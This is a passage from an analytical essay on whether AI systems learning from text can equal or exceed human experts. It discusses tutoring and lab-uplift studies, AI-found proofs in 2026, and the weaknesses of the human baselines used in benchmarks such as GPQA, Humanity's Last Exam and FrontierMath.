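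Collins's laser builders often could not say what made their lasers work. A model might avoid this problem by learning from what experts do rather than from their explanations. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tried this approach with maths tutoring in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*.

Cho and colleagues had 700 records of typed conversations in which a young pupil makes a mistake and a novice tutor replies. For each mistake, an expert had also written the reply they would have given. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors about how they respond to mistakes and turned the answers into a three-step guide. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 of the records and asked it to extract the experts' thinking as a guide of its own.

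Cho and colleagues then recruited 500 people with no experience of maths tutoring and gave each one of the guides or none. Each person replied to five new mistakes. They excluded those who ignored the instructions or failed an attention check, which left 456. GPT-4o scored every reply from 0 to 10 for how useful and how caring it was. The table shows how far the novices fell short of the experts who had answered the same pupils.

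| Guide that the novices received | Average gap to the experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Three steps from interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's guide, written without the records | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's guide, written from the records in exactly three steps | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o's guide, written from the records at any length | −0.09 |

The last guide closed the gap, and its advantage over the experts' own guide was statistically significant. Without the records, GPT-4o relied on its general training and did about as well as the experts had done in their interviews. But the records made no difference to the novices when GPT-4o had to fit its advice into three steps, as the experts' guide did. The successful guide had eight steps, so some of its advantage may come from having room for more advice.

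The content of the advice also makes the title look too strong. The successful guide improved on the experts' guide mainly by making replies more caring, and the difference in usefulness was not significant. The successful guide's second step was to open the reply by acknowledging the pupil's effort, and about 60% of the novices' replies began with something like "Good try". The experts' guide included encouragement only as one option among many. Experts may well have left this step out because it was obvious to them, which would make it tacit knowledge of a sort, but it is not hard to put into words.

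In a separate test, GPT-4o wrote the replies itself. Its overall scores did not differ significantly between using ordinary tips from two university teaching websites and using the guide based on the records. The guide did produce more useful replies than the tips, by 0.4 to 0.6 points, so GPT-4o had learned something specific to maths tutoring from the experts' behaviour.

The scoring is another weakness because GPT-4o both wrote the guides and marked the results. It gave its own guided replies higher marks than the experts' replies. Eight experienced tutors checked a sample, and their marks had a rank correlation with GPT-4o's of 0.79 for caring but only 0.54 for usefulness, which matters more to a pupil struggling with multiplication. Other companies' models gave broadly similar results when used as markers, but nobody measured whether the pupils learned anything.

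Despite these reservations, the method could help a text-trained system acquire relational tacit knowledge, the kind that people could write down but haven't. The method needs records of experts at work, which the public internet mostly lacks, so it supports the extended reading but not the strict one. It also worked here because the tutors did their whole job in typed messages, whereas a laser builder's emails would not show where the capacitor was.

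### Good answers and unsteady hands

The difference between giving advice and doing the work is clearer in laboratory biology. The Virology Capabilities Test, which Jasper Götting and colleagues released in 2025, contains 322 questions about practical problems in virology, with pictures as well as text. Specialists who could search the internet averaged 22% on questions matched to their specialties. OpenAI's model o3 scored 44% on the test and outscored 94% of the specialists it was compared with on their own topics. Because o3 also learned from images and through reinforcement learning, its score is relevant to the looser readings of "trained on text." Still, it shows that a system with no hands-on laboratory experience can answer such questions better than most of the specialists tested.

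Access to language models did not clearly help beginners do laboratory work in a randomised trial that Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues ran in the summer of 2025. The trial had 153 novices attempt a series of laboratory tasks. About half could use the leading models of the time, while the others had only the internet. Four people with the models (5.2%) completed the core series of tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6%). With so few completions, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The group with the models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers' combined estimate was that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the uncertainty ranged from a moderate disadvantage to more than a doubling.

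The two results are compatible because whoever wrote each test question had already noticed that something was wrong and decided which details to include. A novice at the bench may not notice that a sample looks odd, or may leave out the one detail that would explain it. Even with the right advice, the novice still has to carry it out with untrained hands. Better models could generate better questions and interpret camera images, but the novice would still have to practise.

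In maths tutoring, novices could turn advice into better replies within minutes because both the advice and the work were in words, as they are in much of law and theoretical physics.

In experimental fields, an AI system's success depends heavily on who carries out its instructions. Working with novices is a severe test because they lack a trained technician's physical skills. Leading scientists often leave the bench work to others and contribute by choosing experiments and working out why they failed. A system that advised skilled technicians might therefore match much of what those scientists do without having the technicians' skills, although it would still depend on what the technicians noticed and thought to report.

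## Whether a system can surpass the people it learned from

Someone who learns a job only by copying colleagues will also copy their mistakes. Pretraining has the same problem because it rewards a network for matching what people write. A network that perfectly predicts the moves of weak chess players will play weak chess. Similarly, a network that faithfully imitates public text should fall short of the top experts, because they wrote little of that text.

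Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, give a short proof of this. Suppose several experts answer the same questions and a network learns equally from all of them. With unlimited data, the probability it gives to answer y to question x becomes the average of theirs,

f̄(y | x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y | x)

where k is the number of experts and fᵢ(y | x) is the probability that expert i would give that answer. If the network then draws its answers at random from these probabilities, its expected score is the average of the experts' scores, which can't be higher than the best of them.

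The proof is sound, but it covers only a narrow case. A system can select its answers instead of drawing them at random, and it can keep learning after it has trained on the text.

### Cancelling out mistakes

Developers can make a model choose its most probable options more often by lowering a setting called temperature, τ. Each probability is raised to the power 1/τ, and the results are rescaled to add up to one. Suppose that in some chess position 40% of players find the right move and 30% choose each of two blunders. A model that imitates these players exactly finds the right move 40% of the time. At a temperature of 0.1 it does so about 90% of the time, and near zero it almost always plays the players' most common move, which here is the right one.

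A vote can be much better than the voters. If 11 advisers each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least six of them are right is

Σ C(11, j) × 0.6ʲ × 0.4¹¹⁻ʲ ≈ 0.75, summing from j = 6 to j = 11

where C(11, j) is the number of ways to pick j advisers out of 11. With 101 such advisers, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

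Voting does not cancel mistakes that the advisers share. Suppose they all learned from a textbook that is wrong about 30% of the questions, and they all get those questions wrong. To be right 60% of the time overall, each adviser must be right about 86% of the time on the rest. The majority of 11 is then right just under 70% of the time, and adding a thousand more advisers could not raise that above 70%. Voting lowers accuracy on questions that each adviser gets right only 40% of the time, because the majority of 11 is right only about 25% of the time.

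Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on games from the chess site Lichess. They trained small networks to predict the next character in written records of games, using only games by players rated below a set limit. The networks were never given a board or the rules. With the temperature close to zero, a network trained on players rated up to 1000 played at a rating of about 1500, as did one trained on players rated up to 1300. Most of the benefit came from large improvements in a few positions, as one would expect if weak players play reasonably until they blunder.

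A network trained on players rated up to 1500, however, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that random mistakes do not explain the difference between players rated 1500 and 2000. They also found that the stronger players' moves varied less in common positions, which leaves less for a vote to correct.

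These networks learned only from game records, so the experiment shows that even a system on the strict reading can outperform its sources. But a 1500 rating is that of an ordinary amateur, and the method stopped working as the players improved. Zhang and colleagues warn that they have shown errors being removed, not new reasoning. Voting also has a weakness at the top of a field, where an expert may be valuable for being right when nearly everyone else is wrong.

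### Combining what different people know

Zhang and colleagues also prove that a network can surpass experts who are good at different things. Suppose there are ten specialists who each always answer correctly in one field and guess among four options in the other nine. Each scores 32.5% on a test covering all ten fields. For any question, the specialists' average probability is 32.5% for the right answer and 22.5% for each wrong one, so a network that learns these averages and always picks the most probable answer scores 100%.

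This works without any specialist improving, and it is how a system could reach the combined best of all fields. The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that people guess at random outside their own field. In fact they share misconceptions, so the network would have to learn whose answer to trust.

Combining published findings can also produce knowledge that nobody had. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one group of medical papers linked Raynaud's syndrome, which restricts blood flow to the fingers, to unusually thick blood, while another reported that fish oil made blood thinner. The two groups of papers hardly cited each other. Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial later found that it helped some patients. A system trained on every medical journal could look for such links on a scale no person could, although someone would still have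 to run the trials.

Public text also contains results that the people who posted it could not have worked out on their own. Chess sites publish games between programs that no human can beat, and a table of measurements depends on how nature behaves as well as on what the experimenter believes. Predicting such pages well would require abilities that the people who posted them lack, but training is not guaranteed to produce those abilities.

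### Keeping the rare success

Choosing the most common answer by vote discards one that appears once in ten thousand attempts, even if it is a breakthrough, but a checker that tests each answer can keep it. If each attempt has a one in ten thousand chance of success, 10,000 independent attempts have about a 63% chance of including a success, and 50,000 have more than a 99% chance. The checker doesn't need to be able to solve the problem. For example, confirming that two large numbers multiply to give a third takes a moment, even when finding them from the third would take years.

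Search can take a model beyond its usual performance without further training. A model trained only on public text could do this, if a checker counts as a permitted tool. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to find the better answers more often, which is allowed only under the extended reading. An answer that used to appear once in ten thousand attempts may now appear once in a hundred, and the next search starts from the improved model. With a reliable checker, this process may not need human examples. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess from the rules and from games against itself, and beat the leading chess program of the time.

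### What AI systems proved in 2026

Mathematics has hard problems and reliable ways to check solutions. In 2026 AI systems settled several questions that mathematicians had failed to answer for decades, which very few forecasters had expected so soon. The systems could not have copied the answers, because nobody had written them.

In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that however n points are arranged in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows barely faster than n (eventually more slowly than n to any power above 1, such as 1.01). In May an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026).

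The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps built from polynomials, such as the one that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches space near each point, and for this map it is 1 everywhere. The conjecture held that whenever the determinant is a constant other than zero, another polynomial map can undo the first. By July, people working with Anthropic's model Fable had found a counterexample in three dimensions, which also settles the question for every higher dimension. Checking it involves calculating the determinant and confirming that the map sends two different points to the same point. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that this check is extremely quick but that brute force would have been very unlikely to find the example. Making many attempts and checking each one was therefore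 not enough, and the model also had to produce promising attempts far more often than chance would.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November. This conjecture from the late 1970s is about how much calculation a problem needs. The determinant of a table of numbers is a sum of products, some with minus signs, and there are fast ways to compute it. The permanent is the same sum with every minus sign changed to a plus, and VP ≠ VNP implies that there is no fast way to compute it using addition and multiplication. Both proofs have versions in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

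The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, places the important zeros of a certain function on a single line, which determines how closely the prime numbers follow a smooth pattern. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November. He had guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The Lean community certified the 17-million-line Lean proof the next day after several independent checks. Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, also confirmed it by computer, along with a later version of 76,000 lines.

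On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, on the invariant subspace problem. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional Hilbert space (roughly, a space with endlessly many directions) maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero subspace and the whole space. The paper proves that the answer is no by constructing an operator with no such subspace. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), from the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it and a formal version passed computer checkers.

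None of these models learned from public text alone, so the results support the extended and disembodied readings. Training on photographs probably contributed little to a proof about permanents, so the results support the extended reading more strongly than the models' training data might suggest.

### Ten thousand agents and a rumour

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and whether their solutions always stay smooth is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof, found by an internal system, that they do not. A fluid that starts at rest and is driven by a smooth external force can form a shrinking vortex whose speed grows without limit in a finite time, although its total energy stays finite. This establishes two of the four statements that the prize rules accept as a solution, but it does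 not cover a fluid with no external force.

The successful group was about 10,000 copies of a model working at once, which could run code and had access to a stored version of the internet. They found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on this problem produced about 130 billion tokens, more than forty times what a person could read in fifty years. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and verify a version of the proof in Lean.

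People made several important choices. They gave groups of agents different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem, so that some tried to prove smoothness and others tried to disprove it. When about a hundred agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity (the Euler equations), OpenAI's researchers moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also used software to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on.

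Earlier work by mathematicians also helped. Quanta Magazine describes a 2013 result by Thomas Hou and Guo Luo on fluids without viscosity that began to change experts' minds about whether Navier–Stokes solutions could break down. OpenAI launched its effort after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems. According to Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, the rumours concerned Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had spent almost a year on related problems with the help of Claude and OpenAI's Codex.

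Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had adopted his and Alpöge's method. OpenAI denied this, although Scientific American reports that OpenAI's proof used a similar method. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. It says it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from their use of its products helped to improve its models, but considers this unlikely. The dispute makes it harder to tell how much of the idea was the system's own. But Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved a problem about the Euler equations, not Navier–Stokes, so the system went further than anything it could have learned from them.

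The Lean version settles whether the proof is correct, but official recognition takes longer. On 24 October, Todd (2026) wrote in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that formal validation could take several years. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which set the problem, considers a solution for its prize only after publication and two years of general acceptance. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

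### Research without a proof checker

Voting and combining knowledge don't require a way to check answers, so they apply to any field with enough writing. Search and reinforcement learning apply only to the extent that there is a way to tell good attempts from bad ones. AI research falls in between. Researchers can't prove which experiment to run next, but a computer can run the experiment and score the result within hours.

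P-Zero Research has published the full test behind its preliminary finding that Opus 5 matched human experts. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models and 24 human experts on eight new research problems, such as choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts. At least two experts attempted each problem. To separate judgement from programming skill, the models and experts only proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI programmer carried out all the experiments. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on a single chip.

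Jaffe and Sherburn compared each model with the best human attempt at each problem. If the human needed 40 hours of computing to reach a certain score and the model needed 20, the model's multiplier was 2. Opus 5.5 had the highest average multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'.

That is strong evidence that a model can exceed experienced researchers at this kind of work, but weaker evidence that it can exceed top experts. The human standard was the best of a small number of attempts, and nobody knows how the field's leading researchers would have scored. The models' final results also improved much more slowly than their speed in reaching a given score. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the best humans measured how much results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that,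 while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

The tasks also gave the models a quick and accurate measure of progress, which most researchers lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, neither fall was statistically significant, and the experts had not attempted these harder versions. Still, drops of about half would be expected if part of the models' success depends on this feedback.

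Jaffe and Sherburn also checked for new ideas by having another model classify 540 of the models' chosen solutions. None contained a component that was new to the literature, and the better solutions mostly combined or adapted published methods. The human experts' solutions contained no new components either, so this result doesn't distinguish the models from the experts. It suggests that a researcher can do well on these tasks by combining what others know.

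*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026), an Epoch AI report, concludes from early evidence that AI cannot yet automate AI research.

### Choosing the question

TasteVal supplies the problem, but leading scientists also have to choose one. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared AI proposals for studies of American politics with condensed versions of highly cited papers by Jim Snyder, a leading political scientist. This is one of the few tests that use a top expert as the standard. Nineteen models read summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers and wrote roughly 260 proposals. Graders compared these with the condensed papers without knowing which were Snyder's.

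Almost all the models released in 2026 produced better research designs than Snyder's published ones, whereas GPT-4 did so only 9% of the time. But graders usually found Snyder's questions more valuable. The comparison of designs somewhat favours the models, because many of Snyder's papers are decades old and the models could draw on methods developed since. As for the questions, the human graders showed no consistent agreement about which were better, so it is unclear what a model would have to learn to produce better ones.

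In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models the literature from four areas of computing up to the end of 2025, then compared the research ideas the models proposed with papers published in 2026. The proposals matched the papers' ideas only 18% as well as the papers' ideas matched one another. The models often found the right problems but seldom the specific approaches that researchers took.

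A proposal that nobody followed up might be an overlooked opportunity, so Zhong and colleagues also asked experts to review proposals and papers without knowing where they came from. The experts rated the proposals furthest behind the papers on expected success, and those that resembled no human paper did worst. The papers had an advantage because the researchers had already run the experiments and could drop whatever failed. Several of the six models were small and cheap, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest systems.

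If models could judge ideas reliably, they could generate thousands and keep the best, much as they do with proofs. So far they are poor judges. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had models pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for agreement among the researchers themselves. Zhong and colleagues also cite *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that models rate unsound ideas as sound. Even 77% is low for a checker, and training a model to match these preferences would bring back the original objection, because the model would inherit the judges' shared mistakes.

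### From an idea to a laboratory result

In experimental science, the final check on an idea is an experiment, which is often slow, so some tests of AI assess only the ideas. Google Research's *Testing LLMs on superconductivity research questions* examines whether models can discuss competing theories of why certain copper compounds conduct electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures. A good answer would demonstrate that a model knows a difficult literature well, but only measurements can show which theory is right.

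In 2025, José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London asked Google's AI co-scientist, a set of language-model agents that propose and criticise hypotheses, how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Its leading suggestion was that they pick up tails from a range of viruses. The researchers had already confirmed this in the laboratory but had not yet published it. The idea was less original than it first appeared, because the system had read an earlier paper by the researchers that described the DNA taking tails from viruses. The case therefore shows an AI system reaching a conclusion that people had already established by experiment.

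The same year, Stanford researchers and their colleagues described the Virtual Lab, a system in which agents running on GPT-4o planned how to redesign nanobodies, small proteins that can attach to a virus, to work against newer variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. The researchers then made and tested 92 designs, and two bound better to recent variants while still binding to the original virus. This result was new and confirmed in the laboratory, but it did not come from text alone. The agents relied on specialised programs such as AlphaFold, which had learned from measured protein structures, and people did the laboratory work.

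## Comparing AI with experts on test questions

Most comparisons of AI with experts use exam questions with known answers, because confirming a single idea in a laboratory can take months, which is too slow to use in every field. A computer can mark thousands of answers in an hour, and one exam can cover a hundred subjects. Measuring how well experts do on the same questions takes much longer, and the human scores are usually less reliable than the AI scores.

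### What a human baseline requires

Comparing a model's test score with human performance requires people to have answered the same questions, and the result depends heavily on who those people are. GPQA Diamond is a set of four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to the human scores collected in the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, people who had or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field got 81%, while people with similar qualifications in other fields got 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. On an even mix of the three sciences, a specialist working alone would average about 42%. A model that scored 60% would beat that specialist but score lower than a panel of three specialists, one from each science, who each answered the questions in their own field.

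The experts' score of 81% partly reflects how the test's makers chose the questions. They built the Diamond set mainly from questions that experts had answered correctly and most non-experts had not, which raised the experts' score and lowered the non-experts'. PhD-level experts that OpenAI recruited scored 70%, so a model at 75% would be above expert level by their score but below it by the original experts' score.

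Human scores also depend on the time and tools allowed. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the usual figure for elite performance is 90%, scored by one student who had won three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The student had an hour to solve 20 problems by hand and missed two because of arithmetic errors, so a calculator might have raised the score to 100%. With only 20 problems, the student's true success rate could also plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%.

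Pay affects how hard people try. GPQA's non-experts had a financial incentive to do well, but the crowd workers who supply many "average human" scores often earn more by finishing quickly. The Lab cites a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues that concluded existing human baselines are neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support firm comparisons with AI.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam, released in January 2025, has 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects. About a quarter are multiple choice, and the rest need an exact answer. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built the exam, as Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2026) describe in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers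 and people with graduate degrees, wrote questions for a share of $500,000 in prizes.

Some questions draw on the contributors' own experiments, because the organisers wanted to test knowledge that is hard to find on the internet. A model that answers these correctly may have inferred something that was not in its training text. But the contributor has already put the problem into words, which Collins's laser builders often could not do.

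Before a question for Humanity's Last Exam reached human reviewers, leading models of the time tried to answer it, and the organisers generally kept it only if they failed. About 13,000 questions from more than 70,000 attempts passed this filter, and reviewers chose the exam from those. The filter makes the early scores hard to interpret. Suppose a model and a chemist can each answer half of 1,000 questions, with no connection between which ones. If the organisers remove the 500 that the model can answer, the chemist will score about 50% on the rest and the model will score zero, even though they did equally well on the full set. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores are partly by design. Models released later were not used in the filtering, so their scores are fairer, although they may share some of the older models' weaknesses.

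| Model | Correct answers | Calibration error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72 |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 |

Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had the highest score as of 12 February 2026, at 48.4%, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026).

Each model also had to state its confidence in each answer. The calibration error is the typical gap between that confidence and the share of answers that were right. GPT-4o stated high confidence in nearly all its answers, though nearly all of them were wrong. An expert who doesn't know the number of tendons usually realizes it, but GPT-5 was still poor at reporting low confidence when its answers were wrong.

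### The 90% expert score

News reports often compare these results with a human score of about 90%. Live Science, for example, states that human experts score around 90% in their own domains, but gives no source. Phan and colleagues give no human score in their main results or in their account of how they built the exam. They also did not expect their expert reviewers to check every solution in full.

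The closest thing to a human test was an audit in which the organisers recruited students from leading American universities to solve samples of 200 questions. The students, question writers and organisers then discussed any disputed answers until they agreed. From this, the organisers estimated that experts disagree with 15.4% of the official answers. An expert who disagrees with an official answer is marked wrong, even if they are right. By that estimate, experts would score about 85% even after discussing the questions with the people who wrote them, so 90% looks too high as well as unsupported.

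Other checks have found more errors. In biology, chemistry and health, the disagreement rate was about 18% when several reviewers considered each question, and 25% when one reviewer's dissent was enough to count as disagreement. FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science, estimated that about 30% of the answers in chemistry and biology were wrong.

A model's score can depend heavily on the answer key. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), an automatic grader rejected a model's answers to 98 of the exam's 202 text-only physics questions, for a score of about 51%. Experts reviewed the 98 rejections and attributed 86 to faults in the exam, 4 to the grader and 8 to the model. With the faulty questions removed and the grader's errors corrected, the model would have 108 right out of 116, or 93%.

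That figure probably flatters the model, because all 86 of the discarded questions were ones it had lost marks on. A question would have stayed in if the model had matched a wrong official answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found far fewer errors, with incorrect or unphysical official answers to 16 of 99 physics questions. If only 16% of the 202 questions were faulty, the same model would score about 64%. The two studies are not directly comparable, since the second left out multiple-choice and factual-recall questions and later dropped 11 more, some because they were ill-posed. Still, a model's physics score could be anywhere from 51% to 93% depending on who checks the exam, and that range is wider than the gap people usually want the exam to measure. *HLE-Verified* (2026) provides a corrected version of the exam and keeps the questions still in dispute separate.

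### FrontierMath

Epoch AI's FrontierMath avoids some of these problems by covering only mathematics, where people can settle disputes about an answer. Its questions are original, have answers that a program can check, and often take experts hours. The human score of 35% comes from about 40 people, a mix of exceptional mathematics undergraduates and subject specialists, who worked in teams for four and a half hours with internet access.

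The 35% counts every problem that at least one team solved, so it can be much higher than any single team's score. If ten teams each had an independent 10% chance of solving each problem, together they would solve about 65% of them. But the participants were not the world's leading mathematicians, and a specialist with a free month might solve many problems that a team could not solve in an afternoon. The 35% therefore overstates what one good mathematician could solve in an afternoon and probably understates what a top expert could solve with enough time.

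FrontierMath also matters less than it did as a measure of the most AI can do, because every problem in it has a known answer, and in 2026 AI systems settled questions that no mathematician had been able to answer. A test is still useful because it shows how often the same systems fail on hard problems, which a list of famous proofs does not.

### Many tests on one scale

Tests wear out quickly. Once every leading model scores above 90%, a test can't separate them, and its harder replacement is useless for measuring older models because they all score zero. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, deal with this by placing models and tests on a single scale. They assume that a model's score on a test is

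score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Here C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty, and α controls how sharply scores rise as ability increases. When ability equals difficulty, the score is 50%. If α is 2 and the model's ability is 0.55 units above the test's difficulty, the score is σ(1.1), or 75%.

A program finds the values of C, D and α that best fit 1,324 known scores, covering 179 models and 38 tests. Two models that took different tests can be compared through other models that took both. The estimates are 1.60 for GPT-4, 2.09 for GPT-4.5 and 2.65 for GPT-5. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, which explains why tests become too easy. If a leading model scored 50% on a test with α equal to 2, its successors would score 75% after one year, 90% after two and 96% after three.

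Ho and colleagues list several weaknesses of the scale. A single number cannot show that a model is better at some tasks than others. Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on one programming test but worse on one that used images. Any errors in the tests' answer keys also affect the scale. It probably overstates how hard the newest tests are, because almost no model has scored well on them yet. The weighting is also somewhat arbitrary, since splitting one test into two would double its influence.

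### Adding people to the scale

In March 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab included groups of people in the calculation as if they were models. It mainly used technical and scientific tests.

| Group | Position on the scale | When the trend for leading models crosses it |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | May 2025 |
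| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | No date given |
| Top performer | 4.53 | October 2027 (projected) |

The Lab gives a 95% interval of May 2027 to March 2028 for the last date. It warns that tests are imperfect proxies for real skill, and that most groups have only two to four scores, taken from studies with very different participants, time limits and tools. A model that matches domain experts on these tests may not be able to do their jobs. One reader objected that average people are clearly still employable, and the Lab replied that it was claiming only that models match or beat experts' accuracy on these particular closed questions.

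The data do not fully support the group names. The domain expert line is based on the two GPQA scores above and a score on an older test, MMLU, that the test's makers estimated rather than measured. The top performer line is based on the olympiad medallist's 90% on MATH and the best player's 90% on GeoBench, in which models guess where a photograph was taken. Neither score comes from a leading researcher working in their own field. The medallist's score also covered problems at every level of difficulty, but the Lab applied it to the hardest level.

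The interval also ignores uncertainty about where the top performer line should be, and this could move the date a long way. Rearranging the formula gives a group's ability from its score s on a single test:

C = D + (1/α) ln(s / (1 − s))

If α is 1, a score of 19 out of 20 gives an ability 0.75 units higher than a score of 18. The crossing dates in the table imply that models gain about 0.8 units a year, so if the line depended on that test alone, one arithmetic mistake would move the projected date by about eleven months.

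The projected rate of progress is uncertain too. Ho and colleagues' extrapolation reaches only 4.4 units in October 2028, a year after the Lab's date for 4.53. The two scales differ slightly, but much of the gap comes from the assumed rate. Ho and colleagues found that the rate of progress roughly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, so a trend line that starts earlier gives a later date.

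The Lab had to remove eight of the 38 tests to get a sensible order of human groups. With all 38, average people ranked above domain experts. Researchers had mostly given average people common-sense puzzles that are easy for humans but hard for AI, and had given experts difficult science questions. Because the formula counts whatever is hard for AI as hard in general, average people's ability was rated very high. This is a serious objection to using one scale for people and machines, since a model that can solve a PhD-level chemistry problem may not be able to say which way a ball will roll, as a person who can solve it almost certainly could.

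The Lab wrote when it published its results that elite individual performance "remains out of reach for now". That was out of date in mathematics by May, when OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's conjecture about unit distances. The October 2027 date may still be reasonable for other fields, but the scale includes no top performers from those fields, so it can't be used to check the date.

The scale contains no clear example of a strictly text-trained system at expert level. In late 2022 the leading models were language models that had learned from text and human feedback. The domain expert crossing came after October 2024, when every model that set a new record on the original scale was a reasoning model, the kind that developers train heavily through reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o1 or o3 but was still well short of the domain expert line at 2.09. The scale is therefore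 evidence for the extended and disembodied readings.

### Ten abilities and one average

Hendrycks and colleagues start from human psychology instead of existing AI tests. They score ten abilities, worth ten points each, drawn from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Psychologists derived this theory from a century of studies on which mental skills correlate.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
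|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics, but the questions run only from arithmetic to calculus because the scale compares models with a well-educated adult. A model that can prove new theorems therefore gets the same ten points as one that can pass a good school exam. Hendrycks and colleagues scored only these two models, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

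The zero for storing memories is the more informative result. One sample task is to summarise the ending of a draft novel that the user shared the day before. Developers can work around this by adding the earlier conversation to the prompt, but Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "contortion", in which one ability hides the lack of another. They argue that it will not work for tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. Written notes worked in Mirtaheri and colleagues' experiments, which suggests that workarounds can be quite effective, although those experiments were much shorter than an expert's career.

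Adding up the ten scores lets strengths make up for a complete absence. Suppose a system scores 100 in nine domains and 0 in the tenth. The arithmetic mean is

(9 × 100 + 0) / 10 = 90

whereas the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the tenth root, is

(100⁹ × 0)^(1/10) = 0

Hendrycks and colleagues likewise recommend publishing all ten of their scores, not just the total, because a system that scored 90% overall but couldn't store memories would have a kind of amnesia.

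Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a stricter total score, which averages the results of a range of means, from the arithmetic mean to ones that weight weak scores even more heavily than the geometric mean does. GPT-4 falls to 7% and GPT-5 to 24%. Fourati points out that versions of GPT-5 scored 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, which is closer to 24% than to GPT-5's arithmetic mean. This is weak support for the measure, because there is no reason to expect percentages on two unrelated tests to match. By February 2026, Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2.

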